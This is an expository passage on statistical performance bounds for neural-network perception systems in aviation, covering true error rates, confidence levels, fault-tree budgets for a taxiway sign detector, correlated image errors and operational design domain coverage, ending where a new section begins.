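# Statistical performance bounds for learned perception systems in aviation

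## What a performance bound says and why aviation needs one

A learned perception system is software that uses a function fitted to examples to turn sensor data, usually camera images, into detections or measurements. In aviation, these systems detect runways, other aircraft and airport signs. Engineers can't test a system on every image it may receive, so they have to estimate its error rate from a sample. A statistical performance bound is an upper limit on the error rate, derived from such a sample and stated with a confidence level and a description of the inputs for which the limit holds.

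Performance bounds are particularly useful in aviation because regulators already limit the probability of failures, and because the usual method of assuring airborne software, which does not use probabilities, does not work for neural networks.

### Why a runway detector has no traceable code

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a camera-based landing aid for an autonomous cargo aircraft. A neural network receives each image and returns the positions of the four runway corners. Ordinary software then computes where the aircraft is relative to the runway, follows the corners from frame to frame, and checks the result for sudden jumps or impossible geometry.

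The ordinary software can go through DO-178C, the standard guidance for airborne software. Under DO-178C, a developer links every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. A reviewer can also follow the links backwards to find code that implements no requirement. For a rule such as "raise a flag when the estimated position jumps by more than 50 metres", this is tedious but possible, because a specific line of code compares the jump with 50.

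No part of a neural network's code corresponds to the requirement "find the runway". The code mostly multiplies and adds, and it would look much the same in a network that recognised cats. The parameters make the network a runway detector. There are usually millions of them, and nobody can inspect or understand them individually, as Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Durand and colleagues add that different images activate different subsets of the parameters, and that the parameters' values come from training images, not from physics. To trace a parameter to a requirement, someone would first have to trace the training images to that requirement.

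Testing every possible input is not feasible either. A one-megapixel greyscale camera with 256 brightness levels can produce $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different images. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large transport airplanes, the FAA accepts that exhaustive tests of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, and it lets applicants rely on a disciplined development process instead. But much of that process cannot be applied without the tracing. Durand and colleagues therefore treat the network rather like a piece of hardware and ask how often it fails in the conditions of its intended use, without examining its internal workings.

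### The true error rate

"How often" needs a definition. Write $x$ for an image and $f(x)$ for the network's output, and let the indicator $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal 1 when the output is wrong and 0 when it is right. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ turns up in operation. These probabilities together make up the input distribution. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the network's failure probability as

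$$R_P(f) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x),$$

with an integral and a probability density in place of the sum when the inputs are continuous. This is the true error rate, the probability that the system errs on an input that chance picks according to $P$. Machine-learning texts call the same quantity the risk, the generalization error or the out-of-sample error, at least when they score each output simply as right or wrong.

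The subscript $P$ is needed because the error rate depends on the input distribution. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a detector misses the runway in 0.1 percent of clear-weather images, 1 percent of hazy ones and 20 percent of those with a low sun in the frame. If these conditions make up 90, 8 and 2 percent of the images in operation, the true error rate is 0.0009 + 0.0008 + 0.004 = 0.0057. On a route where a low sun makes up 10 percent of the images and clear weather 82 percent, the same network has an error rate of about 0.022.

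Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. An estimated corner position is never exactly right, so the indicator needs a threshold, say five pixels, and a looser threshold gives a lower error rate. Pai's example is a network that detects no-entry signs for taxiing aircraft. It scores a hit when it gives the right label and a correct box around the sign, and any other response to an image containing a sign is a miss.

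Pai attributes the failure probability of such a network to randomness in its inputs. Once training has stopped, the network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output, whether right or wrong. The set of images on which the network errs is therefore fixed, and chance decides whether the next approach includes one of them. Existing software guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities because a bug is either present or absent, and the job is to find it and remove it.

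This argument correctly implies that ordinary software with a bug has a failure probability too. But developers of ordinary code aim for a finished product with no known errors, whereas a network that learned from a finite sample will probably be wrong on some unseen images even if its developers did everything properly. Somebody therefore has to specify and measure its error rate. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) go further in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from the French aviation, rail and car industries. They call machine-learning models stochastic by nature and conclude that current software design standards do not apply to them. Pai's definition doesn't need that premise, because it works even for a network with no internal randomness.

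### The form of a bound

Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ exactly, since that would take the full distribution and the right answer for every image. What a tester can compute is the test error rate, the share of errors in a sample of labelled images. The bound connects the two. In its standard form it reads:

> With confidence $1-\delta$, the error rate of $f$ under distribution $P$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

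Written out, a procedure takes a test set $S$ of $n$ images, computes a limit $\varepsilon(S)$ from it, and satisfies

$$\Pr_{S \sim P^n}\big[\,R_P(f) \le \varepsilon(S)\,\big] \ge 1-\delta .$$

The network $f$ and its true error rate are fixed here, although the error rate is unknown. The computed limit depends on the test set, which varies.

Many sources instead use $\varepsilon$ for a limit on the generalization gap, which is the difference between the true error rate and the measured one. Pai, for instance, uses Hoeffding's inequality, by which the probability that the two rates differ by more than a tolerance $t$ is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$ for $n$ independent images. With $t = 0.012$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this requires 26,393 images. A reader who mistakes 0.012 for the error rate will badly misjudge the sign detector, whose permitted miss rate is about 0.124 per image.

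The terminology can also be confusing. Some of the learning literature calls the tolerance "accuracy" and $\delta$ "confidence", but Pai drops both words because they mean other things in certification. The runway network of Durand and colleagues also gives each detection a "confidence" score, and they discard detections that score below 0.7. That score is an output of the network for one image and is unrelated to $1-\delta$.

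### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

A bound contains two probabilities, and confusing them can hide a large shortfall. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to images in operation, and $\delta$ applies to the draw of the test set.

Suppose a requirement allows a detector to miss the runway in at most one image in 10,000. A tester draws 917 independent images, and the detector finds the runway in every one. The tester reports with 99.99 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most about 1 percent. A later reader sees "99.99 percent", subtracts it from one to get 0.0001, and mistakenly concludes that the test shows the detector meets the requirement.

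But this confidence applies to the limit $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A detector with a true error rate of 0.01 gets through 917 independent images without an error with probability $0.99^{917}$, which is about 0.0001, and a worse detector has a smaller chance. So the test rules out error rates above one in 100 with great confidence, but it provides little evidence that the rate is as low as the permitted one in 10,000. A detector that misses one image in 500, twenty times the permitted rate, would pass the same test about one time in six.

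Raising the confidence level takes much less data than lowering the limit on the error probability. With error-free tests, 459 images support a limit of 0.01 at 99 percent confidence. Doubling the number of images raises the confidence to 99.99 percent, but lowering the limit to 0.0001 at 99 percent confidence takes 46,050 images, about a hundred times the original number. A test report with a very high confidence level may therefore still establish little about the system.

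The confidence level describes the procedure, so it is a subtler mistake to read "95 percent confidence" as "a 95 percent probability that this network meets the limit". If many teams each drew their own test set for the same network and computed a 95 percent bound, on average at least 95 in 100 of those bounds would be true. A single team can't tell whether its bound is one of the false ones. When a bound is false, the true error rate may be just above it or far above it, and $\delta$ doesn't indicate which. Calculating the probability that one particular network is good enough requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief about the network's error rate, and that prior has to be justified.

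### Where the images come from

A network can score perfectly on its training images by memorising them, so its performance on those images is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Developers therefore split their data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set and use the validation set to compare candidate networks and settings, often many times. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that uncontrolled repetition can turn the validation set into a second training set. Developers reserve the test set for evaluating the network they finally choose.

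The third set quickly loses its value with repeated use. Twenty candidate networks might each be slightly worse than the limit and have a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If their errors fall on unrelated images, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, permits evaluating several models on the test set but says that doing so without careful control can invalidate the guarantees.

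Durand and colleagues have a separate certification team hold the certification set. Developers never see its images, and no landing sequence contributes images to both the training and the certification set. The team may still give developers the evaluation results and general characteristics of the failures so that they can improve the network. This is sensible engineering, but once developers revise the network in light of those results, it is strictly no longer independent of the certification set. A valid bound for the revised network then requires new images or a correction.

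The simplest bounds also need test images that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw affects another and every image comes from the same distribution, here $P$. Video frames are not independent, since two frames a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same scene. The certification set of Durand and colleagues holds 3,488 images from nine flights. If those were independent draws and the network got all of them right, they would support a limit of roughly 0.0009 at 95 percent confidence. Because they are not independent, that limit would be too low. Keeping landing sequences apart stops training images from leaking into the test, but the test images still depend on one another.

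Engineers specify $P$ through the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the intended operating conditions. Durand and colleagues define it as an exhaustive list of the conditions in which the model will operate "and their expected proportions". A bound requires those proportions, because a range such as "glide slopes between 1 and 7 degrees" fits infinitely many distributions. In their demonstration, Durand and colleagues let the glide slope follow a normal distribution with mean 3 degrees and standard deviation 0.3 degrees, truncated at 1 and 7 degrees. A test set that covered the range evenly would yield a bound for an aircraft that flies steep and shallow approaches as often as normal ones, which no real aircraft does. Deliberately adding rare cases is still good practice, provided that the calculation weights them by how often they occur, as Durand and colleagues recommend.

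### What every bound takes for granted

Each bound from a test set rests on the following assumptions, or on an explicit correction for the failure of one of them.

1. The definition of an error matches what matters for safety, and the labels are right. Balduzzi and colleagues allow for small annotation and sensor errors even in careful data.
2. The network in the aircraft is the network that the testers examined. It does not go on learning, and its conversion to run on airborne hardware, which can change the numerical precision of the parameters, has not altered its performance. Durand and colleagues compute their final figures on the converted version for this reason.
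3. The test images are a random sample from $P$.
4. The draws are independent.
5. The test set played no part in building or choosing the network.
6. Operation actually produces inputs according to $P$. Cima and colleagues call a match between the inputs and the distribution identified in development an essential prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data.

The confidence level covers none of these. It accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample from $P$, so if $P$ is wrong, even a bound at 99.99 percent confidence applies to some other operation. The test error rate won't reveal the problem either, because a sample from the wrong distribution can look normal.

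### How rare a failure has to be

Regulators classify failures by the severity of their consequences and require the more severe ones to be less likely. A failure's quantitative safety objective is its highest acceptable average probability per flight hour or per operation. Severity also determines the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous the development must be, from E (least) to A (most). The probability limit for a given severity varies widely between types of aircraft. The table combines FAA guidance for transport airplanes with the FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which covers small airplanes. The figures are upper limits per flight hour, and the letters are typical DALs, which for small airplanes are those of the primary system.

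| Severity | Typical effect | Transport | Class I | Class II | Class III | Class IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D | 10⁻³, D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁴, C | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁵, C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few | 10⁻⁷, B | 10⁻⁵, C | 10⁻⁶, C | 10⁻⁷, C | 10⁻⁷, B |
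| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, A | 10⁻⁶, C | 10⁻⁷, C | 10⁻⁸, B | 10⁻⁹, A |

Class I aircraft typically have a single piston engine and weigh at most 6,000 pounds. Class II has the same weight limit but covers aircraft with several engines or a turbine, Class III aircraft are heavier, and Class IV is commuter aircraft. Failures with no effect on safety have no probability requirement.

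For Class I, the FAA started from a historical rate of about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. It attributed a tenth of those accidents to the airplane's systems and divided the result among roughly ten potentially catastrophic failures, which gives 10⁻⁶ each. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the 10⁻⁹ for large aircraft as a target of one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, divided equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions. The European advisory text *AMJ 25.1309* makes the same division. The FAA treats these figures as orders of magnitude and accepts a factor of two or three as still "on the order of" some limits. It regards meeting the figures as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough. It also requires that no single failure, however improbable, be able to cause a catastrophic failure.

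According to Pai, probabilities have so far applied to hardware, which wears out and breaks, and DALs to software, which doesn't. A learned component doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its developers can follow a rigorous process and still deliver something that fails to detect runways. Pai therefore expects regulators to ask for both a DAL and a probability. A performance bound is one way to provide evidence for that probability.

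Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest limits in the table. An error-free test would need about three billion independent trials to support a limit of 10⁻⁹ at 95 percent confidence. Safety engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components with assumptions about how failures spread through the system, and Delseny and colleagues observe that they have never established such figures by counting failures. The target can be much less strict for a single learned component with backups. In the illustrative hazard table of Durand and colleagues, failing to detect the runway is a major failure with DAL C and a permitted probability of 10⁻⁴ per approach. That probability can't be compared directly with a test error rate, because an approach contains many images and the system may still find the runway after missing it in one of them.

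## From an aircraft safety objective to an error rate per image

The people who train a network need to know how often it may be wrong on a single image, but a safety objective sets a limit per approach or per flight hour. Pai derives a per-image limit for the No Entry sign detector, which is part of an emergency braking system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft gets close to an area it must not enter. Pai calculates the permitted miss rate, meaning the share of images containing a sign in which the network fails to find it, from the permitted probability of a failed warning. The result depends heavily on an assumption about how misses in successive images are related.

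### The budget for a missed sign

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) presents the original safety assessment, which Pai revises. It begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and grades each by severity. Pilots already look out for No Entry signs, and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. The assessment therefore grades a failed alert as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

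That grade applies only to the alert. Pai leaves out the system's ability to brake the aircraft by itself. An earlier paper, *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, graded three uses of one sign-reading network. The network needs only DAL D if it reads signs aloud to the pilot, DAL C if it brakes when the pilot doesn't react, and DAL B or A if it guides an aircraft that taxis autonomously. The permitted error rate therefore depends on how the network is used, so a network that is good enough for one aircraft may not be good enough for another.

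The next step is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures can cause the system to fail, the total probability is roughly the sum of their probabilities, so each component gets a share of the total. In Pai's tree, the alert can malfunction because of the cockpit warning system, the braking controller, other hardware or the learned component. Pai also corrects the earlier tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. A system that is switched on and working can still give no alert because the network has missed the sign.

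By convention, engineers enter only hardware failures in a fault tree. Pai also enters "insufficient performance" of the learned component as an event with its own probability. The justification is that the network has a true error rate, which a fault tree can use like any other probability.

The learned component's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, citing averages of two No Entry signs and four hours per flight. The units are hard to follow, but the halving makes sense if each flight has two taxi operations, one before take-off and one after landing, with one sign in each. The four-hour average is then needed only to convert 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight into 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, a tenth of the limit for a minor failure. If the aircraft passed two signs in a single taxi operation, the allowance for each sign would be only half of the 2 × 10⁻⁴.

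### Twelve images and one decision

The system collects the network's outputs for 12 successive images and confirms a sign only if enough of them contain a detection, in any order. The number 12 comes from the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the brakes decelerate the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared, and detection starts 85 metres from the sign. On a simple calculation, reaction and braking take up about 66 metres. The aircraft covers the remaining 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, which is enough time for 12 images at ten per second.

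Pai requires at least six detections out of 12. Six misses are therefore tolerable, and the system overlooks the sign when there are seven or more. Let $p$ be the miss rate per image and $M$ the number of misses. If every image has the same miss rate and the images are independent, $M$ follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of overlooking the sign is

$$\Pr(M \ge 7)=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

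If $p = 0.1$, one particular pattern of seven misses and five detections has probability $0.1^7 \times 0.9^5$, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. There are 792 such patterns, which together contribute 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and nine or more add almost nothing. The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

The probability rises steeply with $p$ and reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai therefore limits the true miss rate to 0.124 and the rate measured in testing to 0.1. The gap allows for error in estimating the rate from a finite test set.

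Other confirmation rules give other limits:

| Detections required out of 12 | Misses that defeat the rule | Probability of overlooking the sign at a miss rate of 0.1 | Highest miss rate that meets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.17 |
| 6 | 7 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.124 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 |

(Pai takes the limits from a graph and gets slightly higher values for the five- and seven-detection rules, 0.177 and 0.087.)

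A component with a budget of two failures in 10,000 can miss one image in ten because the confirmation rule requires seven misses for a failure, and seven independent misses are far less likely than one. For the same reason, the permitted miss rate changes far less than the budget does. If the failure were major instead of minor and the budget a hundred times smaller, the permitted miss rate would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.06. If the images really were independent, developers could meet strict safety objectives with fairly high error rates per image.

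### The looser limit in the earlier study

Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, although they acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. A Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events and has no upper limit, so the binomial is clearly the better choice for 12 images and a miss rate far from zero. The binomial gives a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ of overlooking a sign. This is twice the effective budget and matches the figure before halving, which may or may not be a coincidence.

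But the Poisson distribution alone can't explain the looser limit, so something else in the 2024 calculation must account for it. A Poisson count with the same mean, 12 × 0.19 = 2.28, reaches eight or more with probability 0.0025, which would have made 0.19 look worse. With the five-detection rule and a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the same method would allow a miss rate of only about 0.13.

The two studies disagree by a factor of about 1.5 on the permitted miss rate. The assumption they share matters much more.

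### When images fail together

The 12 images show the same sign from almost the same position within about a second. If the sign is dirty or a lamp post hides half of it, every image shows the same defect. Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that the network's outputs must be too, because the network is deterministic and keeps no memory of earlier images.

In the simplest case, the errors are completely dependent, and the network misses the sign either in all 12 images or in none. The confirmation rule then does not reduce the miss rate. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the system overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

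Some forms of dependence are worse than complete dependence. At a miss rate of 0.1, 12 images contain 1.2 misses on average. Overlooking a sign takes at least seven misses, so the probability of overlooking one is at most 1.2/7, or about 0.17. It reaches this maximum if misses always come in groups of exactly seven. To meet the budget under any form of dependence, the miss rate must be at most 7 × 0.0002/12, or about 0.00012. Independence therefore raises the permitted miss rate by a factor of roughly 1,000.

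Real images fall in between, but a little dependence is enough to exceed the budget. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a low sun dazzles the camera at one sign in 100, and that the network misses 60 percent of the images at those signs and 9.5 percent at all others. The overall miss rate is still 0.1, and the images of any one sign are independent of each other once the lighting is fixed. But at a sign with glare the chance of seven or more misses is 67 percent, so the system overlooks about 0.67 percent of all signs, 33 times the budget. Almost all of the overlooked signs are ones with glare. Measuring only the overall miss rate would not reveal this.

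The binomial model also assumes the same miss rate in every image. Pai argues that this holds because all the images come from the same source. That is doubtful, since the sign looks almost 30 percent larger at the end of the 19 metres than at the start, but differing miss rates matter little. If the images were independent, differing rates would make seven or more misses no more likely than under the binomial with the same average rate. Dependence between images is the more serious problem because it can make that many misses more likely.

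### Pai's defence

Pai answers that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements, and that verification must use realistic, correlated data. Pai adds that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", because they were derived from it. Random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong, so a network that does at least as well as the random model should meet the objective too.

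The rule about verification is sound and prevents the worst misuse. Pai's requirements include the original one, that the system overlook a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. A team that tests this requirement on whole encounters with signs doesn't need the binomial model, because each encounter counts as one trial, whatever happens among its 12 images. Even if the system overlooked no signs, the team would need about 15,000 independent encounters to support the limit at 95 percent confidence.

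The claim about construction is weaker. The derivation shows that a miss rate of 0.1 meets the objective if the images are independent, and Pai agrees that they are not. The dazzled detector meets the miss-rate requirement but fails the objective by a factor of 33. A miss rate per image can't establish that the network is "at least as good as random", which would have to mean that it overlooks signs no more often than the binomial predicts.

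A network could exceed the limit of 0.1 and still be safe, even though Pai also calls the derived requirements the minimum. A detector that missed exactly every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5 but would never overlook a sign, since it would always score six detections out of 12. No real detector behaves like that, but the example shows that the limit of 0.1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for the objective. It is better to use the limit as a design target before there is a system to test, and to base the safety claim on tests of whole encounters. If those tests are too expensive, the team needs a measured value for the correlation between images.

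One of the derived requirements is too strict even under the model's own assumptions. Pai limits the share of misses in a group of 12 images to 0.187, which is the binomial mean plus one standard deviation. Three misses exceed that limit. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and independent images would have three or more misses in about 11 percent of groups, although the confirmation rule allows six. If applied to every group, the requirement would reject a network that meets the budget by a wide margin.

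### Misses and false alarms

Pai's derivation counts only missed signs. It covers taxi operations in which a sign is present and assumes that the scene contains nothing a network could mistake for one, so false alarms can't arise. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic and suggests a multinomial model, which would count several kinds of error at once. In the fault tree, false confirmations and missed signs both count as malfunctions of the learned component, so their combined probability would have to stay within the limit set for that component.

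Requiring five detections instead of six makes the confirmation rule overlook fewer signs, as the table above shows, but makes false confirmations more likely. If the network reports a sign in 5 percent of images that contain none, again independently, the chance of a false confirmation in a group of 12 images is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ when the rule requires six detections and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ when it requires five.

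A taxi operation may pass one No Entry sign, but ten minutes of taxiing at ten images per second contain 500 separate groups of 12 images, and each group could produce a false alert. About one taxi operation in 180 would have a false alert with the six-detection rule, and about one in 11 with the five-detection rule. A pilot who hears that many false alerts will probably start to ignore the true ones. If the system can brake by itself, each false alert may stop an aircraft on a busy taxiway.

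### Rates per image, per encounter and per flight hour

A probability of failure can change enormously depending on what counts as a failure and which unit of exposure is used. For a sign detector, encounters with signs are a better unit than flight hours, because a long cruise adds hours without adding signs. Hours make more sense for a system that runs throughout the flight, but then someone has to decide how many wrong outputs amount to a failure.

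*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, works through this problem for networks that estimate a quantity, such as one that helps a helicopter line up with a runway. Dalla Corte uses the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is larger than a safety threshold, instead of the average error, because a good average can hide a few dangerous outliers. The exceedance rate plays the same role as Pai's miss rate.

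The thesis caps the exceedance rate at 10 percent if the worst failure is minor and 5 percent if it is major, minus an allowance for the generalization gap in both cases. Dalla Corte chose these values as ambitious but achievable, and relies on monitors and backup functions for the rest of the safety argument. Unlike Pai's 0.1, the values do not come from a probability in the hazard assessment. The permitted exceedance rate is only halved from minor to major failures, although the permitted probability of failure falls by a factor of 100.

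As a possible next step, Dalla Corte converts the exceedance rate into a probability per flight hour. Suppose a network produces ten outputs per second, or 36,000 per hour, and 5 percent of them exceed the threshold. If a single exceedance counts as a failure, the hourly probability of failure is $1-(1-0.05)^{36{,}000}$, which is practically 1. If a failure takes ten exceedances in a row, Dalla Corte's formula, $\tfrac{N}{k}p^k$ for $N$ outputs, exceedance rate $p$ and $k$ consecutive exceedances, gives about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the same network. The second figure again depends on the assumption that exceedances are independent, but ten within one second are probably a single event. Dalla Corte leaves these conversions out of the proposed process because of that assumption.

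Regulators haven't settled how to turn a safety objective into an error rate. Under EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, as Dalla Corte quotes it, performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. Pai points out that the guidance doesn't explain how to get from a safety objective to a metric. EASA has since put a proposed new issue of the guidance out for consultation.

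### Why average precision does not convert

Developers of object detectors usually report average precision. A detector scores each detection and keeps those above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of kept detections that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects found, or one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies.

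Average precision can't serve as a failure probability because it combines misses with false alarms and averages over thresholds that the aircraft will never use. Suppose one detector finds 90 percent of signs with no false alarms and misses the rest at every threshold. Another eventually finds every sign, but one in ten of its detections is false at every threshold. Both have an average precision of 0.9. At their lowest thresholds, the first has a miss rate of 0.1, while the second misses nothing but raises false alarms.

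Dmitriev and colleagues require their sign-reading network to reach an "average precision" above 95 percent, though they say they chose the figures in their system requirements arbitrarily. They compute this measure as correct detections divided by real signs, which is recall, so here the figure does convert into a miss rate per sign and image. However, on images with poor light or visibility, they also accept a missed sign as a correct response. That may be reasonable when testing whether the network behaves acceptably outside its intended conditions, but a pilot who relies on the alert in fog still misses the sign.

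The network scored above 99 percent on about 150 flight simulator images covering four airports and on about 50 frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. The developers chose the frames so that at least one image tested each requirement. This checks coverage but doesn't reproduce how often each kind of image occurs in operation.

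## Describing the operating inputs and sampling test data from them

To reproduce those frequencies, a team first writes them down as an input distribution. It derives this distribution from the concept of operations, which describes where, when and how the aircraft will fly. The team then draws test images from the distribution, or draws them some other way and corrects the result.

### From planned flights to frequencies

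The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of a two-year project for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. It distinguishes the operational domain, which covers the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which refines it for the learned component and can add parameters. For example, the operational domain might be daytime cargo landings at twelve paved airfields. The ODD of a runway detector would add the angle between the sun and the camera's line of sight, which hardly matters to the rest of the aircraft. EASA's definition of the ODD, reproduced in the report, also includes the correlations between parameters where appropriate.

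*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) calls for a list of every operating condition and its expected proportion, as Durand and colleagues do. For a camera system that detects other aircraft, the list includes location, weather, time of day, traffic, the attributes of the other aircraft and the characteristics of the camera. For a runway detector, the obvious parameters are distance, glide slope, sun angle, weather and runway type. Nobody knows in advance which parameters affect the network's error rate, so it is safer to start with a long list and shorten it after testing.

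The limits of the operation set the range of each parameter. For example, the maximum distance is the distance at which the aircraft first needs the runway's position. EASA calls a data point an outlier if it falls outside the range of at least one parameter, and a performance bound doesn't cover outliers.

To estimate the frequencies, a team can build a table with one row per recorded approach. The aircraft's track gives the distances and the glide slope. The date, time, position and runway heading determine the sun angle, and the airport weather report closest to the time of the approach gives visibility, cloud and rain. Traffic records show how many landings each runway receives. The table is already an estimate of the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of values occurs.

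An error rate per image requires one more adjustment, because some approaches produce more images than others. A camera taking ten images per second takes 143 per kilometre at 70 metres per second and 286 at half that speed, so the slower aircraft counts twice as much per kilometre.

Estimating each parameter separately and multiplying the results is easier, but it can badly misjudge how often conditions occur together. Suppose that 10 percent of approaches have a low sun and 10 percent have haze. If these were independent, 1 percent of approaches would have both. But mist often forms around sunrise, and if 40 percent of the low-sun approaches are also hazy, the true figure is 4 percent. If a detector misses half of the images with both conditions, they add 0.02 to its error rate instead of 0.005.

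Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, distinguish dependencies that follow from physics, such as the sun's position, from those that must be estimated from data, such as haze at sunrise. When records are too sparse to count every combination, a team can fit a model such as a copula, a function that combines the separate distributions of several parameters into a joint distribution. However, each additional pair of parameters may bring further correlations to measure.

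Old records may also describe a different operation from the one planned. Pilots of small aircraft delay or divert in poor visibility, so records of their landings under-represent fog. An autonomous cargo aircraft with a fixed timetable might land in fog regularly. The operator then has to replace some of the recorded frequencies with forecasts based on its plans.

### Completeness and representativeness

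EASA calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the actual inputs. A test set can have either property without the other, and a bound depends on the test set being representative.

Suppose a cargo operator makes 80 percent of its landings at night (the numbers in this and later examples are invented). Its network misses the runway in 3 percent of night images and 0.2 percent of day images, so the true error rate is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.002 = 0.0244. The test team collects 50,000 independent night images and 50,000 independent day images. This covers both conditions thoroughly, but the test error rate will be close to 0.016. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit of about 0.02 at 95 percent confidence, which is below the true error rate. Collecting more images in the same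 proportions would move the limit closer to 0.016.

A representative sample, on the other hand, can miss rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one approach in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 approaches will contain no example of it about 61 percent of the time. The bound still holds, because such a rare condition can add at most about 0.0001 to the error rate. But if the condition is fresh snow at one airfield, for example, the network might fail on every approach there for a week without much effect on the average error rate. Gariel and colleagues therefore suggest separate limits on misses and false alarms in specific situations, such as when another aircraft is very close, and verifying those limits requires a complete test set.

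### Counting cells

The usual way to measure completeness is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, or bins. Each combination of bins is a cell. With $B$ for the set of all cells and $B_{\text{cov}}$ for those that contain at least one test case, the coverage ratio is

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{|B_{\text{cov}}|}{|B|}.$$

Each new parameter multiplies the number of cells by its number of bins. For a runway detector, a grid with ten bins for distance, six for glide slope and six for sideways offset has 360 cells. Adding six bins for the sun's height and eight for its direction raises this to 17,280. Adding five levels of visibility and four runway types raises it to 345,600, and the grid still omits rain, snow and runway lighting.

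Stefani and colleagues applied the ratio to VerticalCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They used five parameters: relative altitude (100 bins), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (32 each), the time to closest approach (60) and the previous instruction (nine values). These give 55,296,000 cells. They then merged all previous instructions into one bin, and did the same with the other aircraft's vertical speed because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. This left 192,000 cells. Their database of 1.97 million recorded states filled 6,455 of them, or 3.36 percent. A low figure was expected because nobody had designed the scenarios for coverage, but it shows that a large data set can leave most of the input space unsampled.

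They next removed cells they considered irrelevant. With ten seconds left and a closing speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can change the gap by only 533 feet. If the gap is more than 633 feet, it can't shrink to the 100 feet that counts as a near collision. They also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Of the remaining 76,416 cells, the data covered 2,001, or 2.62 percent. The removed cells included more than two thirds of those the data had filled.

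The argument from physics is convincing, and the method produces a list of empty cells that engineers can turn into new test scenarios. Merging the other aircraft's vertical speeds is harder to accept, because the stated ODD includes climbing and descending aircraft and the data contain none. The same data could fill at most 58,095 cells of the original grid, about 0.1 percent. The reduced grid also doesn't suit a bound on the overall error rate. A needless instruction to climb when two aircraft are already moving apart is still an error, so a representative sample has to include such encounters.

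Even full coverage would prove little about performance, because a single test case fills a cell whether or not the system handles it correctly. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Weighting the conditions

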